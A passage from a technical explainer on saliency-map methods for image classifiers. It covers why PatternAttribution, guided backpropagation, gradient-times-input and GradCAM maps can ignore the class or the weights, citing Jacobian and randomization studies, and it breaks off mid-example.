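In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that σ1/σ2 exceeded 6 for almost all of the pattern matrices. High ratios in single layers do not prove that the chain collapses. For example, diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) each have a ratio of 3, but their product has a ratio of 1. But there is a reason to expect successive pattern matrices to align. Let e be the direction along which a layer's input varies most. If e dominates and we ignore the ReLU, the next layer's input varies mostly along the vector with entries w_i · e, one for each neuron i. The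 next layer's patterns point roughly along that vector, so the signal they send back does too. The pattern of neuron i has a component along e with the same sign as w_i · e. The neurons' contributions along e therefore add up instead of cancelling, so a signal along the strong direction of one layer passes into the strong direction of the layer below.

The published formula strengthens this tendency. PatternNet uses separate patterns for inputs that make a neuron fire and inputs that do not. In the formula for a firing neuron, *Learning how to explain neural networks* subtracts a term containing the neuron's average output over all inputs. Sixt and colleagues instead use the average over the inputs that make it fire, which turns the formula into a covariance. Before normalisation, the published version equals this covariance plus a positive multiple of the neuron's average input, which has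 no negative entries after a ReLU layer. If the average input is similar for different neurons, the extra term makes their patterns even more similar.

Sixt and colleagues remark that a user of PatternNet might even want the chain to converge, if it converges to the signal direction. But cov(h) is computed over images of all classes, so its first eigenvector does not depend on the class being explained. A map that follows this eigenvector may show what typically varies in the network's inputs but not what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

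### Why multiplying weights and patterns can align the layers

PatternAttribution is harder to analyse. At each layer, its backward pass uses the transpose of W ⊙ A, where W is the weight matrix, A is the matrix of patterns with one row per neuron, and ⊙ is the element-wise product. The singular values of W and A do not determine those of W ⊙ A, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove convergence with the known inequalities for such products.

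One case can be worked out in full. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, cov(h) is the identity matrix and the pattern is a = w/|w|². Each entry of w ⊙ a is then a squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights, so it cannot be negative. Take the weight matrix

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

One neuron computes the sum of the inputs and the other computes their difference. The two singular values are equal, so a chain built from W alone keeps all signals apart. The patterns are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the element-wise product is

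W ⊙ A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

which has rank 1. Squaring has removed the minus sign, which was the only difference between the two neurons. Relevance from either neuron now spreads equally over both inputs.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, every entry of W ⊙ A is non-negative and each row sums to 1, even if the inputs' variances differ. In the backward pass, these rows become columns of shares like those of the z+ rule, so a deep chain of these matrices converges under the same conditions. When the variances are equal, the shares are those of the w² rule, a deep Taylor decomposition rule for layers whose inputs can be negative.

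But the inputs to a real layer are correlated, and correlation can make entries negative again. With the covariance matrix from the power iteration example, a neuron with weights (1, −0.5) has the pattern (1.33, 0.67), so w ⊙ a is (1.33, −0.33). The denominator of the pattern formula still makes the entries add up to 1, but they are no longer shares because one of them is negative.

Correlated inputs can reverse the comparison between the two methods. For the neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pattern matrix had a ratio of 9, but W ⊙ A is the identity matrix, which has a ratio of 1. So PatternNet nearly merges these two neurons, while PatternAttribution keeps them apart. When the inputs are uncorrelated, PatternAttribution is the method that merges the sum and difference neurons.

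However, a few negative entries may not prevent a collapse. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with entries of both signs, and the chains still converged when the negative entries had a small enough weight relative to the positive ones. PatternAttribution's behavior in a trained network therefore has to be measured.

### The matrix between two layers

To see how well neighbouring layers align, Sixt and colleagues decomposed the backward matrix of each layer of VGG-16 into U_l Σ_l V_l. They then computed

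T_l = √Σ_l V_l U_(l+1) √Σ_(l+1)

The square roots split each layer's stretch into two equal factors, one for each neighbour, so T_l describes how two adjacent layers connect. Multiplying all the T_l together, with the outermost factors included at both ends, recovers the whole chain.

When diag(3, 1) is followed by itself, T has a ratio of 3, the same as each layer. When it is followed by diag(1, 3), T has a ratio of 1. So when the ratio of T is lower than that of the layers on either side, their strong directions are not aligned. In larger matrices, the ratio of T can also exceed that of both layers, for instance when their strongest directions align but their second strongest do not.

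The inter-layer matrices had lower ratios than the single layers for the weights W alone, but higher ratios between some successive layers for W ⊙ A. This suggests that the element-wise product aligns those layers. The first singular value was also considerably larger relative to the second for W ⊙ A than for W.

This supports an explanation of the collapse but does not prove it. The evidence comes from one set of patterns for one network, and Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also cut the 3 × 3 kernels into 1 × 1 kernels, which leaves out the mixing between neighbouring positions, and T_l contains no ReLU masks. The evidence that PatternAttribution converges comes from passing signals back through whole networks, where it converged more slowly than PatternNet.

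### Does the plain gradient escape?

The plain gradient keeps the signs of the weights, and the T_l ratios suggest that VGG-16's layers are poorly aligned. When Sixt and colleagues passed signals back through trained networks, the signals for gradient ⊙ input did not converge. They state more generally that the gradient does not converge to rank 1. This holds for the classifiers they tested, but no theorem guarantees it for every network.

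The other evidence on this question comes from studies of Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to an earlier layer's outputs. The gradient chain without the class vector v_k is the transpose of the whole network's Jacobian. None of the four studies described below compares saliency maps for different classes, so any conclusion about maps is an inference from their results.

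A network's weights are random before training, so random matrices are a natural starting point. Suppose each layer stretches by diag(3, 1), with a random rotation between each layer and the next. The strong directions of successive layers then range from nearly aligned to nearly perpendicular. In the long run, the ratio σ1/σ2 of the product still grows by a factor of about 4/3 per layer, compared with 3 for perfect alignment. It grows because a layer fully undoes the previous stretch only when their strong directions are exactly perpendicular, and random rotations rarely produce that orientation.

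In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) multiply random matrices whose entries are distributed symmetrically around zero, with a random mask after each matrix that switches off each neuron with probability 1/2. They prove that the singular values of this product have the same distribution as those of the Jacobian of a ReLU network at initialisation. Results about such products therefore apply directly to gradients before training.

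Their main theorem is that the logarithm of a signal's squared length after many layers is approximately normally distributed. For Gaussian weights, its variance is 5 times the sum of 1/width over the layers, so it depends on depth relative to width. For sixteen layers of 512 neurons, the variance is about 0.16, and the length hardly varies between random networks. For fifty layers of 50 neurons, the variance is 5, and the length can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

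Rescaling a saliency map removes the length of the signal, so this theorem alone is not enough to predict what the viewer sees. The signal's direction follows from older results that Hanin and Nica build on. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, each singular value of the product grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate, called a Lyapunov exponent. If the two highest rates differ, σ1/σ2 grows exponentially and the product approaches rank 1, even though it has both positive and negative entries.

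Collapse is very slow in wide networks. For Gaussian matrices of width n with half the neurons switched off, a standard calculation gives a gap of about 1/n between the two highest growth rates, so the ratio grows by a factor of about e^(1/n) per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, sixteen layers increase it by less than 2%, and a hundredfold increase takes about 4,600 layers. Sixt and colleagues' simulated chains of positive matrices collapsed after only about seven layers.

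Hanin and Nica compare their matrices with models from physics in which every entry is positive, so the contributions of different routes through the layers always add up. The difference arises because their own matrices have both positive and negative entries, which makes these contributions largely cancel and keeps any single direction from quickly dominating. Because of this cancellation, the gradient maps of an untrained network of ordinary depth and width should still depend on its last layer.

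### Shattered gradients and skip connections

Random gradient chains have another weakness that affects comparisons between images. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the slope at one point gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

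Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it fires. In a random network, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths that are active for both. They assume that half the neurons in each layer fire for either input and a quarter fire for both, so a neuron that fires for one input has an even chance of firing for the other. A path through L layers that is active for one input is therefore active for the other with probability 1/2^L, which is also the correlation between the two gradients. For ten layers, this is about 0.001.

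The assumption doesn't hold for every pair of inputs. For example, two inputs close enough to switch on exactly the same neurons have the same gradient. But on average, the assumption is a good description of networks with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's values. Without batch normalisation, the share of neurons that fire for both inputs rises with depth, and the gradients should shatter less. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, so the figure of 1/2^L is probably too pessimistic for it.

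Skip connections in a residual network (ResNet) change the calculation because they add each block's input to its output, so some paths bypass the block and its masks. Each added block doubles the variance of the gradient, because the skip path and the block contribute equally. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by only 1.5, because the block contributes half as much as the skip path. The correlation after L blocks is therefore (3/4)^L, or about 0.06 after ten blocks.

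With batch normalisation, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L for a network of L layers. Many designs also scale down the output of each block before adding it to the skip path. For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with a scaling factor of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 without scaling. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is practically zero.

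Skip connections also slow the approach to rank 1. The Jacobian of a residual block is I + J, where I is the identity matrix for the skip path and J is the Jacobian of the layers it skips. If J is diag(0.2, 0.1) in every block, the product of ten copies of J has a ratio of largest to smallest singular value of 2^10 = 1,024. For ten copies of I + J, the ratio is (1.2/1.1)^10, or about 2.4.

Shattering and rank-1 convergence are easy to confuse because both can make gradients uninformative as depth increases. Shattering means that one output has unrelated gradients at different inputs, while rank-1 convergence means that different outputs have the same gradient pattern at one input. A network could have both, in which case all classes would share a single pattern at each image, and that pattern would change unpredictably between similar images. So a map that varies greatly between images might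 still not depend on the class.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured how closely the gradients for different images resembled white noise. The resemblance grew with depth, and much faster in networks without skip connections. Like the gradients shown in a gradient map, these were taken with respect to the input, but they were gradients of the training loss instead of a chosen logit.

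The theory applies to networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and call its effect on training an open problem, but they give evidence that it makes training harder. They initialised very deep networks with mirrored weights, so that each layer's ReLUs cancelled out and the network began as a linear function. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the gradients were not shattered at the start. At 198 layers without skip connections, these networks performed about as well as a ResNet, while an ordinary ReLU network did worse than a linear model.

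### Training can align the layers

Training moves the weights away from their random starting values, and in some networks it aligns them. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove this for networks without ReLUs, whose output is simply W_L … W_2 W_1 x. The network must separate two classes with a single output number, and some linear function must be able to separate them perfectly. Then, as training continues:

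- The loss approaches zero and the size of every weight matrix grows without bound.
- Each matrix, divided by its size, approaches a rank-1 matrix.
- The strongest output direction of each layer lines up with the strongest input direction of the next.

The proof uses a quantity that training leaves unchanged. If the training steps are infinitely small, the difference

W_(k+1)ᵀ W_(k+1) − W_k W_kᵀ

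stays the same throughout. Suppose it starts at zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. Then neighbouring layers always have the same non-zero singular values, and the directions match at the joint. The last layer has only one output, so it is a single row and has rank 1. The layer before it must therefore have rank 1 too, and so on down to the first layer. If the difference does not start at zero, it still stays fixed while the weights grow, so it eventually becomes negligible. Ji and Telgarsky prove matching results for ordinary gradient descent with suitably chosen step sizes.

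Aligned layers can also produce the same output with smaller weights. Suppose two rank-1 layers together must stretch an input ninefold. If they are aligned, each can stretch by 3, and the squares of their stretches add up to 18. If their directions meet at 45 degrees, the stretches must multiply to about 12.7, and their squares add up to at least 25.5.

This differs from the collapse under the z+ rule in what it means for the map. Ji and Telgarsky's network computes a linear function with one output, so its gradient is the same vector for every input, and that vector describes the function completely. When the network is trained with the logistic loss on suitable data, the vector's direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The chain has rank 1 because the network has learned to use only one direction of the input.

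The same holds for any plain gradient chain. If the Jacobian from the input to a late layer is nearly rank 1 at some image, small changes to that image can move the late layer almost only in one direction. Two classes would then have nearly the same gradient map, up to scale and sign, because their logits respond to the same change in the pixels. A z+ or PatternAttribution chain can become nearly rank 1 even when the network's Jacobian is not, and in that case the maps are similar because of the attribution rule.

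Ji and Telgarsky's theorem does not cover ReLUs or multiple classes, but they also trained AlexNet, a convolutional network with ReLUs, on CIFAR-10. For each of its three dense layers, they divided the largest singular value of the weight matrix by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values). This ratio is 1 for a rank-1 matrix and can be as low as 1/64 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. After training, it was well above the minimum in all three layers. This shows that each layer concentrates on a few directions, but not whether those directions match between layers, and the product of the matrices depends on that match.

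### Alignment in residual networks

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared directions across layers. They trained ResNets on five image datasets and computed the Jacobian of each block, leaving out the skip path. They checked whether the strongest directions of one block were also the strongest directions of the others. The directions did not match before training, but after training the strongest input and output directions matched each other and matched across almost all pairs of blocks.

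The number of matching directions grew with the number of classes. In a fully connected ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ten singular values of each block were clearly larger than the rest. Once the alignment had developed, the largest singular value shrank with depth, to about 1/i for block i. This fits the observation that an image's representation moves through the network in equal steps along a straight line, since after i steps, adding 1/i of the distance covered moves it exactly one more step.

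Li and Papyan did not compute saliency maps, but their results suggest what should happen to the gradient chain. If block i stretched the matching directions by 1 + 1/i and left all others unchanged, sixteen blocks would make the matching directions 17 times as strong as the rest. This is an upper limit, since the 1/i pattern holds only in the later blocks. Even that limit is far below the exponential growth in a non-negative chain. If ten directions grow together, the ratio between the first and second singular values stays near 1. The gradient would lose directions that do not matter for any class, while the maps of different classes could remain distinct.

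This inference depends on how evenly the ten directions grow. If one grew faster than the others, it would gradually dominate the maps of all classes. With only two classes, the collapse can in theory be more complete. Li and Papyan analyse a simplified model of that case, in which training optimises the Jacobians directly and penalises their size, and prove that one of its best solutions has aligned Jacobians of rank 1.

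Their setup may also exaggerate the effect. They used an unusually strong penalty on large weights (weight decay), which strengthens the alignment, and evaluated the Jacobians on training images. They warn that other inputs may behave differently. The alignment appeared in all the networks they report, including inaccurate ones such as a fully connected ResNet that reached 30.4% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

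When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from networks with eight blocks, the alignment between blocks disappeared. They could not test sixteen blocks, because those networks failed to train without skip connections. Sixt and colleagues studied VGG-16, which also has no skip connections, and found that the ratios for the plain weights fell between one layer and the next. The first study examined Jacobians and the second examined weights without masks, but both suggest that such networks do not align their layers on their own. If so, the alignment that Sixt and colleagues saw in PatternAttribution would come from multiplying the weights by the patterns.

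## Why can a map resemble the image even when the weights are random?

PatternAttribution multiplies a layer's weights by patterns estimated from a large set of images. Other methods use element-wise operations that depend on the one image they explain, and these operations can copy the image's outlines into the map. A viewer who sees a bird in the map may take the map for an explanation, even if a network with random weights gives nearly the same map.

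A map can resemble the image even when the weights are random because the attribution method itself can carry the image's structure into the map. Guided backpropagation and its relatives apply a second ReLU to the backward signal, gradient ⊙ input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and class activation methods add up the activations of a late layer.

### A second ReLU on the way back

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014. It combines the gradient's mask, which blocks the signal at neurons that did not fire, with the mask of DeconvNet (the deconvolutional network described earlier), which blocks negative signals. Let z be a neuron's value before the ReLU in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the neuron passes back R if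 z > 0 and R > 0, and zero otherwise.

In the two-input network at x = (1, 1), the signal that reaches the hidden units is (1, −1). Multiplying it by W_1ᵀ gives the gradient, (1, 0). Guided backpropagation first sets the negative entry to zero, and multiplying the resulting (1, 0) by W_1ᵀ gives (1, 1). The second input gets the same score as the first, although it has no effect on the output. If the weight on u2 is −0.1 instead of −1, the gradient becomes (1, 0.9), but guided backpropagation still gives (1, 1). As with the z+ rule, the size of a negative weight in the last layer makes no difference.

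Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), these signals decrease the activation of the unit that the user wants to visualise. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is what excites a unit, since u1 excites y and both inputs excite u1. But the result no longer describes how y responds to x2.

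The theorem on non-negative chains does not apply to guided backpropagation, because its weight matrices keep their negative entries, and its maps lose information about the class for a different reason.

### How random filters can redraw an image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one dense layer that computes the logits. All weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let y_j be the j-th patch of the image, w_i the i-th filter, and V_ij the weight from filter i at patch j to the chosen logit. Guided backpropagation then assigns to patch j

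Σ_i [V_ij]⁺ w_i, summed over the filters with w_i · y_j > 0

and adds up these contributions wherever patches overlap.

A filter fires on a patch only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. Each filter that fires is therefore a positive multiple of the patch plus a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts point in all directions equally often, so with many filters they cancel, while the parts along the patch add up to a sum that looks like the patch. The factors [V_ij]⁺ are never negative and don't depend on the filters' directions, so they don't change this result.

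Of the four filters (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), only the first two fire on the patch (1, 0), and their sum is (2, 0), a multiple of the patch. The values of V_ij weight the filters differently for each class, but with hundreds of filters the sum still points along the patch, so the map is a copy of the image for every class.

The same reasoning explains why the other two methods fail to copy the image in this network. The gradient keeps the signs of V_ij, so it adds some of the filters that fire and subtracts others at random. With weights 1 and −1, the two filters above give (1, 2) − (1, −2) = (0, 4), which is unrelated to the patch. DeconvNet keeps only positive V_ij but includes filters that did not fire, and the average of all the filters is zero. Nie and colleagues prove that both maps approach random noise as the number of filters grows. Copying the image requires both masks,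 one to select the filters that match the patch and one to remove negative weights so that those filters do not cancel.

DeconvNet doesn't use a mask of which neurons fired, but max-pooling gives it an approximate one. A pooling layer sends the signal back only to the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood, and that value usually belongs to a neuron that fired. The two masks don't match exactly, and Nie and colleagues think this may cause the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet maps.

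The last step of the proof ignores the image's borders and assumes that all patches, treated as vectors, have the same length. Patches of real photographs differ in length. Before this step, the derivation divides each patch by its length, so a dim patch comes out as strongly as a bright one. For real photographs, the theory therefore predicts a copy of the photograph with its contrast evened out.

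The number of filters needed is roughly p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch and ε is the tolerated error. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 takes a few thousand filters at most. A dense layer treats the whole image as one patch, so for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, p is 150,528 and the same error takes about 15 million neurons. Small filters are therefore a cause of the resemblance, along with the backward ReLU.

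Nie and colleagues tested these predictions on a photograph of a cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, the guided backpropagation map showed the cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise. In a random dense network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three maps were noise. Even with the photograph reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, a dense layer of 70,000 neurons produced a poorer picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made the DeconvNet map readable. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph in fine detail, but the gradient map was still noise.

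### What training adds to the copy

The assumption of random filters no longer holds after training. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges tend to activate few filters and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

Their argument that these maps still ignore the class is less rigorous. They picked two neurons in the first dense layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly the same. They infer that all neurons in this layer send nearly the same pattern back to the pixels. If so, every class gets the same map, because the backward ReLU allows only positive multiples of that pattern. But a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input. Neurons with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms,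 yet after the backward ReLU their signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not overlap.

The experiments are better evidence. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed.

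One experiment tested which layers matter by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading them into the dense layers as well made no visible difference. The map therefore contains information about which patches the convolutional filters respond to, but almost none about the dense layers, which choose the class.

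Such a map can still help locate objects. Binder et al. (2022) report that guided backpropagation clearly beats several gradient-based methods in tests that hide parts of the image.

### RectGrad and its threshold

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the sharpness of guided backpropagation without copying the image. They attribute the noise in gradient maps to irrelevant features that pass through the network's ReLUs. To show this, they replaced a 10 × 10 patch in the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels. The trained network's gradient maps were non-zero on the patch, although the patch was useless for the task and test accuracy hardly changed. A non-zero gradient means that the logit responds to the patch, so Kim and colleagues go too far when they call such maps untruthful. The maps accurately show the network's responses,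 including those that do not help it classify images.

Their method, RectGrad, multiplies a neuron's activation a by the signal R that comes back to it and passes R on only if

a · R > τ

At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero. With the threshold τ = 0, this is guided backpropagation ⊙ input with the negative scores removed. Adding a small constant to the activations a gives the corresponding version of DeconvNet. In practice, τ is set to a percentile q of the products in each layer. The maps hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so τ stays near zero and the map stays close to guided backpropagation ⊙ input. They recommend values of q above 80 for highlighting important regions instead of reconstructing the image, and used q = 98 in their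 comparisons.

Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad with q = 98 and found that its maps did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Kim and colleagues argue that the image recovery theory does not cover RectGrad, because the product a · R is not Gaussian and the threshold varies between layers, but a method can behave as a theorem describes even when it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Kim and colleagues also found that RectGrad maps changed when a small perturbation of the image changed the predicted class. This is weak evidence that the last layer matters, because the perturbation also changes the activations, which enter the rule directly.

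### Multiplying by the input

Gradient ⊙ input uses the unaltered gradient, so a backward ReLU cannot explain why its maps resemble the image. Its last step multiplies the gradient by the image. In integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the factor is the difference between the image and a baseline. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) attributes the failure of integrated gradients in randomization tests on images to this factor, which does not depend on the weights.

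Adebayo and colleagues measured how much the input image contributes to the product without using a network. They took an ImageNet image x and two random vectors u and v of the same size, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v. The products were similar even when u and v were very different. A map that multiplies the image by the gradient could therefore consist mostly of the image whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it often does.

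The effect is strongest for sparse images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels have scores of zero whatever the gradient is, because their values are zero. Only the strokes of the digit can have nonzero scores, so the map always has the digit's shape.

Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image x have the value 1 and the rest are 0, and the entries of u and v are independent Gaussian numbers. The correlation across pixels between the absolute values of x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v is then about 0.58, even though u and v are unrelated. If the image has no blank background and its brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation falls to about 0.30. If all pixels are equally bright, it is zero. If the signs are kept, the correlation is zero in all three cases, because the random vectors determine the signs and the image affects only the size of the scores. These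 correlations probably understate how alike the maps look, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, which evens out the random factors and leaves the brightness.

Multiplying by the input has a good justification, since the product measures contribution rather than sensitivity, as in the investment example. A blank pixel contributes nothing to the output of a linear model, so its score should be zero. Adebayo and colleagues note that for a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise and integrated gradients gives a noisy version of the image. Both maps are correct for what they measure, so the integrated gradients map should resemble the image.

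This defence holds only if zero is the right reference value. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the blank areas on its left side, where an 8 would have ink. A network may well use those areas, and its gradient there can be large, but gradient ⊙ input always scores them zero.

Unlike the backward ReLU, multiplying the gradient by the image loses no information about the weights at nonzero pixels, because dividing the map by the image recovers the gradient there, including its dependence on the last layer. This dependence is just hard to see, particularly in a map that shows absolute values. Gupta and Arora (2019) propose computing maps for all classes and comparing them at each pixel, to remove pixels that matter less for the chosen class than for other classes.

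### Edges without any multiplication

Even a plain gradient map can show the outlines of an image drawn by random weights. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter w to a grey-scale image, then a ReLU, and adds up all the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter fired and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends on the image only through nine zeros and ones, and can take at most 512 different values. In a uniform area, the nine entries are all the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of entries changes and so does the gradient.

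For example, suppose a one-dimensional image is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and the filter subtracts each pixel from the next. The filter fires only at the step from 0 to 1, so the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). The non-zero scores get their positions from the image and their values from the filter.

This seems to conflict with the theorem of Nie and colleagues, in which the gradient of a random network is noise. The difference is in the last layer, where adding up all the results gives every position an output weight of 1, so nothing cancels. The signal reaching the ReLU is then positive everywhere, so guided backpropagation gives exactly the same map as the gradient. The example shows how ReLU masks can produce edges in the map, but the output weights of an ordinary classifier have both signs and can cancel much of this structure. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the principle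 extends to networks with several convolutional layers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. For photographs classified by Inception v3, a deep image classifier, the detector's output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Multiplying a photograph by its edge map gave a picture much like the saliency maps from methods that multiply by the input.

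The comparison does not prove that these maps ignore the network, because a network may rely on edges too. But a viewer cannot tell from the map alone whether the network uses the highlighted edges. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because an object's edges look like sensible evidence for its class.

### Class activation maps and the unseen part of an image

Class activation methods take the image's structure from the activations of a late convolutional layer. The best known is GradCAM. Each filter v of this layer produces an activation map B_v, a coarse grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. GradCAM computes the gradient of the logit at every position of this grid and averages it into a single coefficient α_v. The saliency map is

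ReLU(Σ_v α_v B_v)

which the software then enlarges to the size of the image. The backward pass covers only the layers after the grid, so the weights that distinguish the classes enter through the coefficients. GradCAM accordingly passes the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

GradCAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it loses information about which positions affect the output. Suppose one filter responds equally to the top and the bottom of an image, so its activations are B = (1, 1). The next layer multiplies the top activation by 2 and the bottom one by 0, so the gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is α = 1. GradCAM then gives (1, 1), although the bottom has no influence on the output. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which gives (2, 0).

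Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this problem in theory and by experiment. Their theoretical network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and a linear layer. They set all the linear weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, and draw the filters and the remaining weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². For more than 20 filters, they prove that the expected GradCAM score at a position is at least

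((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

where m is the image patch at that position, ‖m‖ is its length, and h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the grid before and after pooling. The bound is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half, which the output ignores apart from a small overlap at the boundary.

This result holds on average over random networks, and it depends heavily on the final ReLU in the GradCAM formula. For given activations, the coefficients α_v are random with mean zero, so the weighted sum of the activations is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, which makes the average positive. At any given position in the lower half, the GradCAM score is therefore zero in roughly half of the random networks.

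The theorem also applies only before training, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. The network's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid of positions, and they fixed the first dense layer's weights at zero for the lowest nine rows. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. The network still ranked the right class in its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

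They then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. They made the STACK-MIX images by joining parts of two photographs, and the STACK-GEN images with an image generator. They treated each map as a vector of scores and divided the length of the part in the unseen strip by the length of the whole. The table gives the average ratio, multiplied by 100, for GradCAM and several variants. The figures for Opti-CAM come from *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025).

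| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each number is the square root of the unseen strip's share of the squared scores, written as a percentage. GradCAM's 22.7 therefore means that the strip holds about 5% of the squared scores. That is well below the 24% in a map with the same score everywhere, which would get 49.1, but the correct value is zero. The test images are unusually hard for these methods because the unseen strip contains the kind of animal that the coefficients favour.

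HiResCAM's perfect score has a limit too. The five grid rows that the dense layer can use correspond to roughly the top 80 pixel rows after enlargement. But each grid position responds to a much larger area of the image, so pixels down to row 170 can influence the output. HiResCAM still leaves most of the area between rows 80 and 170 blank.

GradCAM's gradient averaging is harmless in networks like ResNet-50, which average each activation map over all positions and then apply a linear layer. The gradient for each map is then the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it, and GradCAM agrees with HiResCAM apart from the final ReLU. The problem arises in networks like VGG-16, whose dense layers can treat positions differently.

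GradCAM maps are coarse, so some users multiply them entry by entry with a guided backpropagation map, a method called Guided GradCAM. The fine detail in the result comes from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the class. The GradCAM map only determines which parts of that detail remain visible.

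## How is a map's dependence on the weights measured, and what do the measurements show?

A viewer cannot tell by looking at a Guided GradCAM map how much of it comes from the weights, so researchers change something that should change the map and check whether it does. They have changed the network's weights, the labels of its training images, the class being explained, and the signal that travels back through the layers.

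### Replacing trained weights with random ones

The parameter randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues compares two maps for the same image and class, one from a trained network and one from the same network with some of its weights replaced by random numbers. If the two maps are nearly the same, the trained network's map contains little information about those weights.

The test has two versions. Cascading randomization starts with the layer that outputs the logits and works down, randomizing the weights one layer at a time until the whole network is random. Independent randomization randomizes the weights of a single layer and leaves the others trained.

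The first step of the cascade is the easiest to interpret. Replacing the last layer leaves every earlier activation and ReLU mask unchanged, so the map can change only through the signal backpropagated from the last layer. Later steps also change the activations, which many attribution rules use directly, so their maps can change for that reason alone.

The two-input network shows what can happen at this first step. At x = (1, 1), replace its last row of weights, (1, −1), with the random numbers (0.3, −2). The output falls from 1 to −1.4, and the three methods respond differently:

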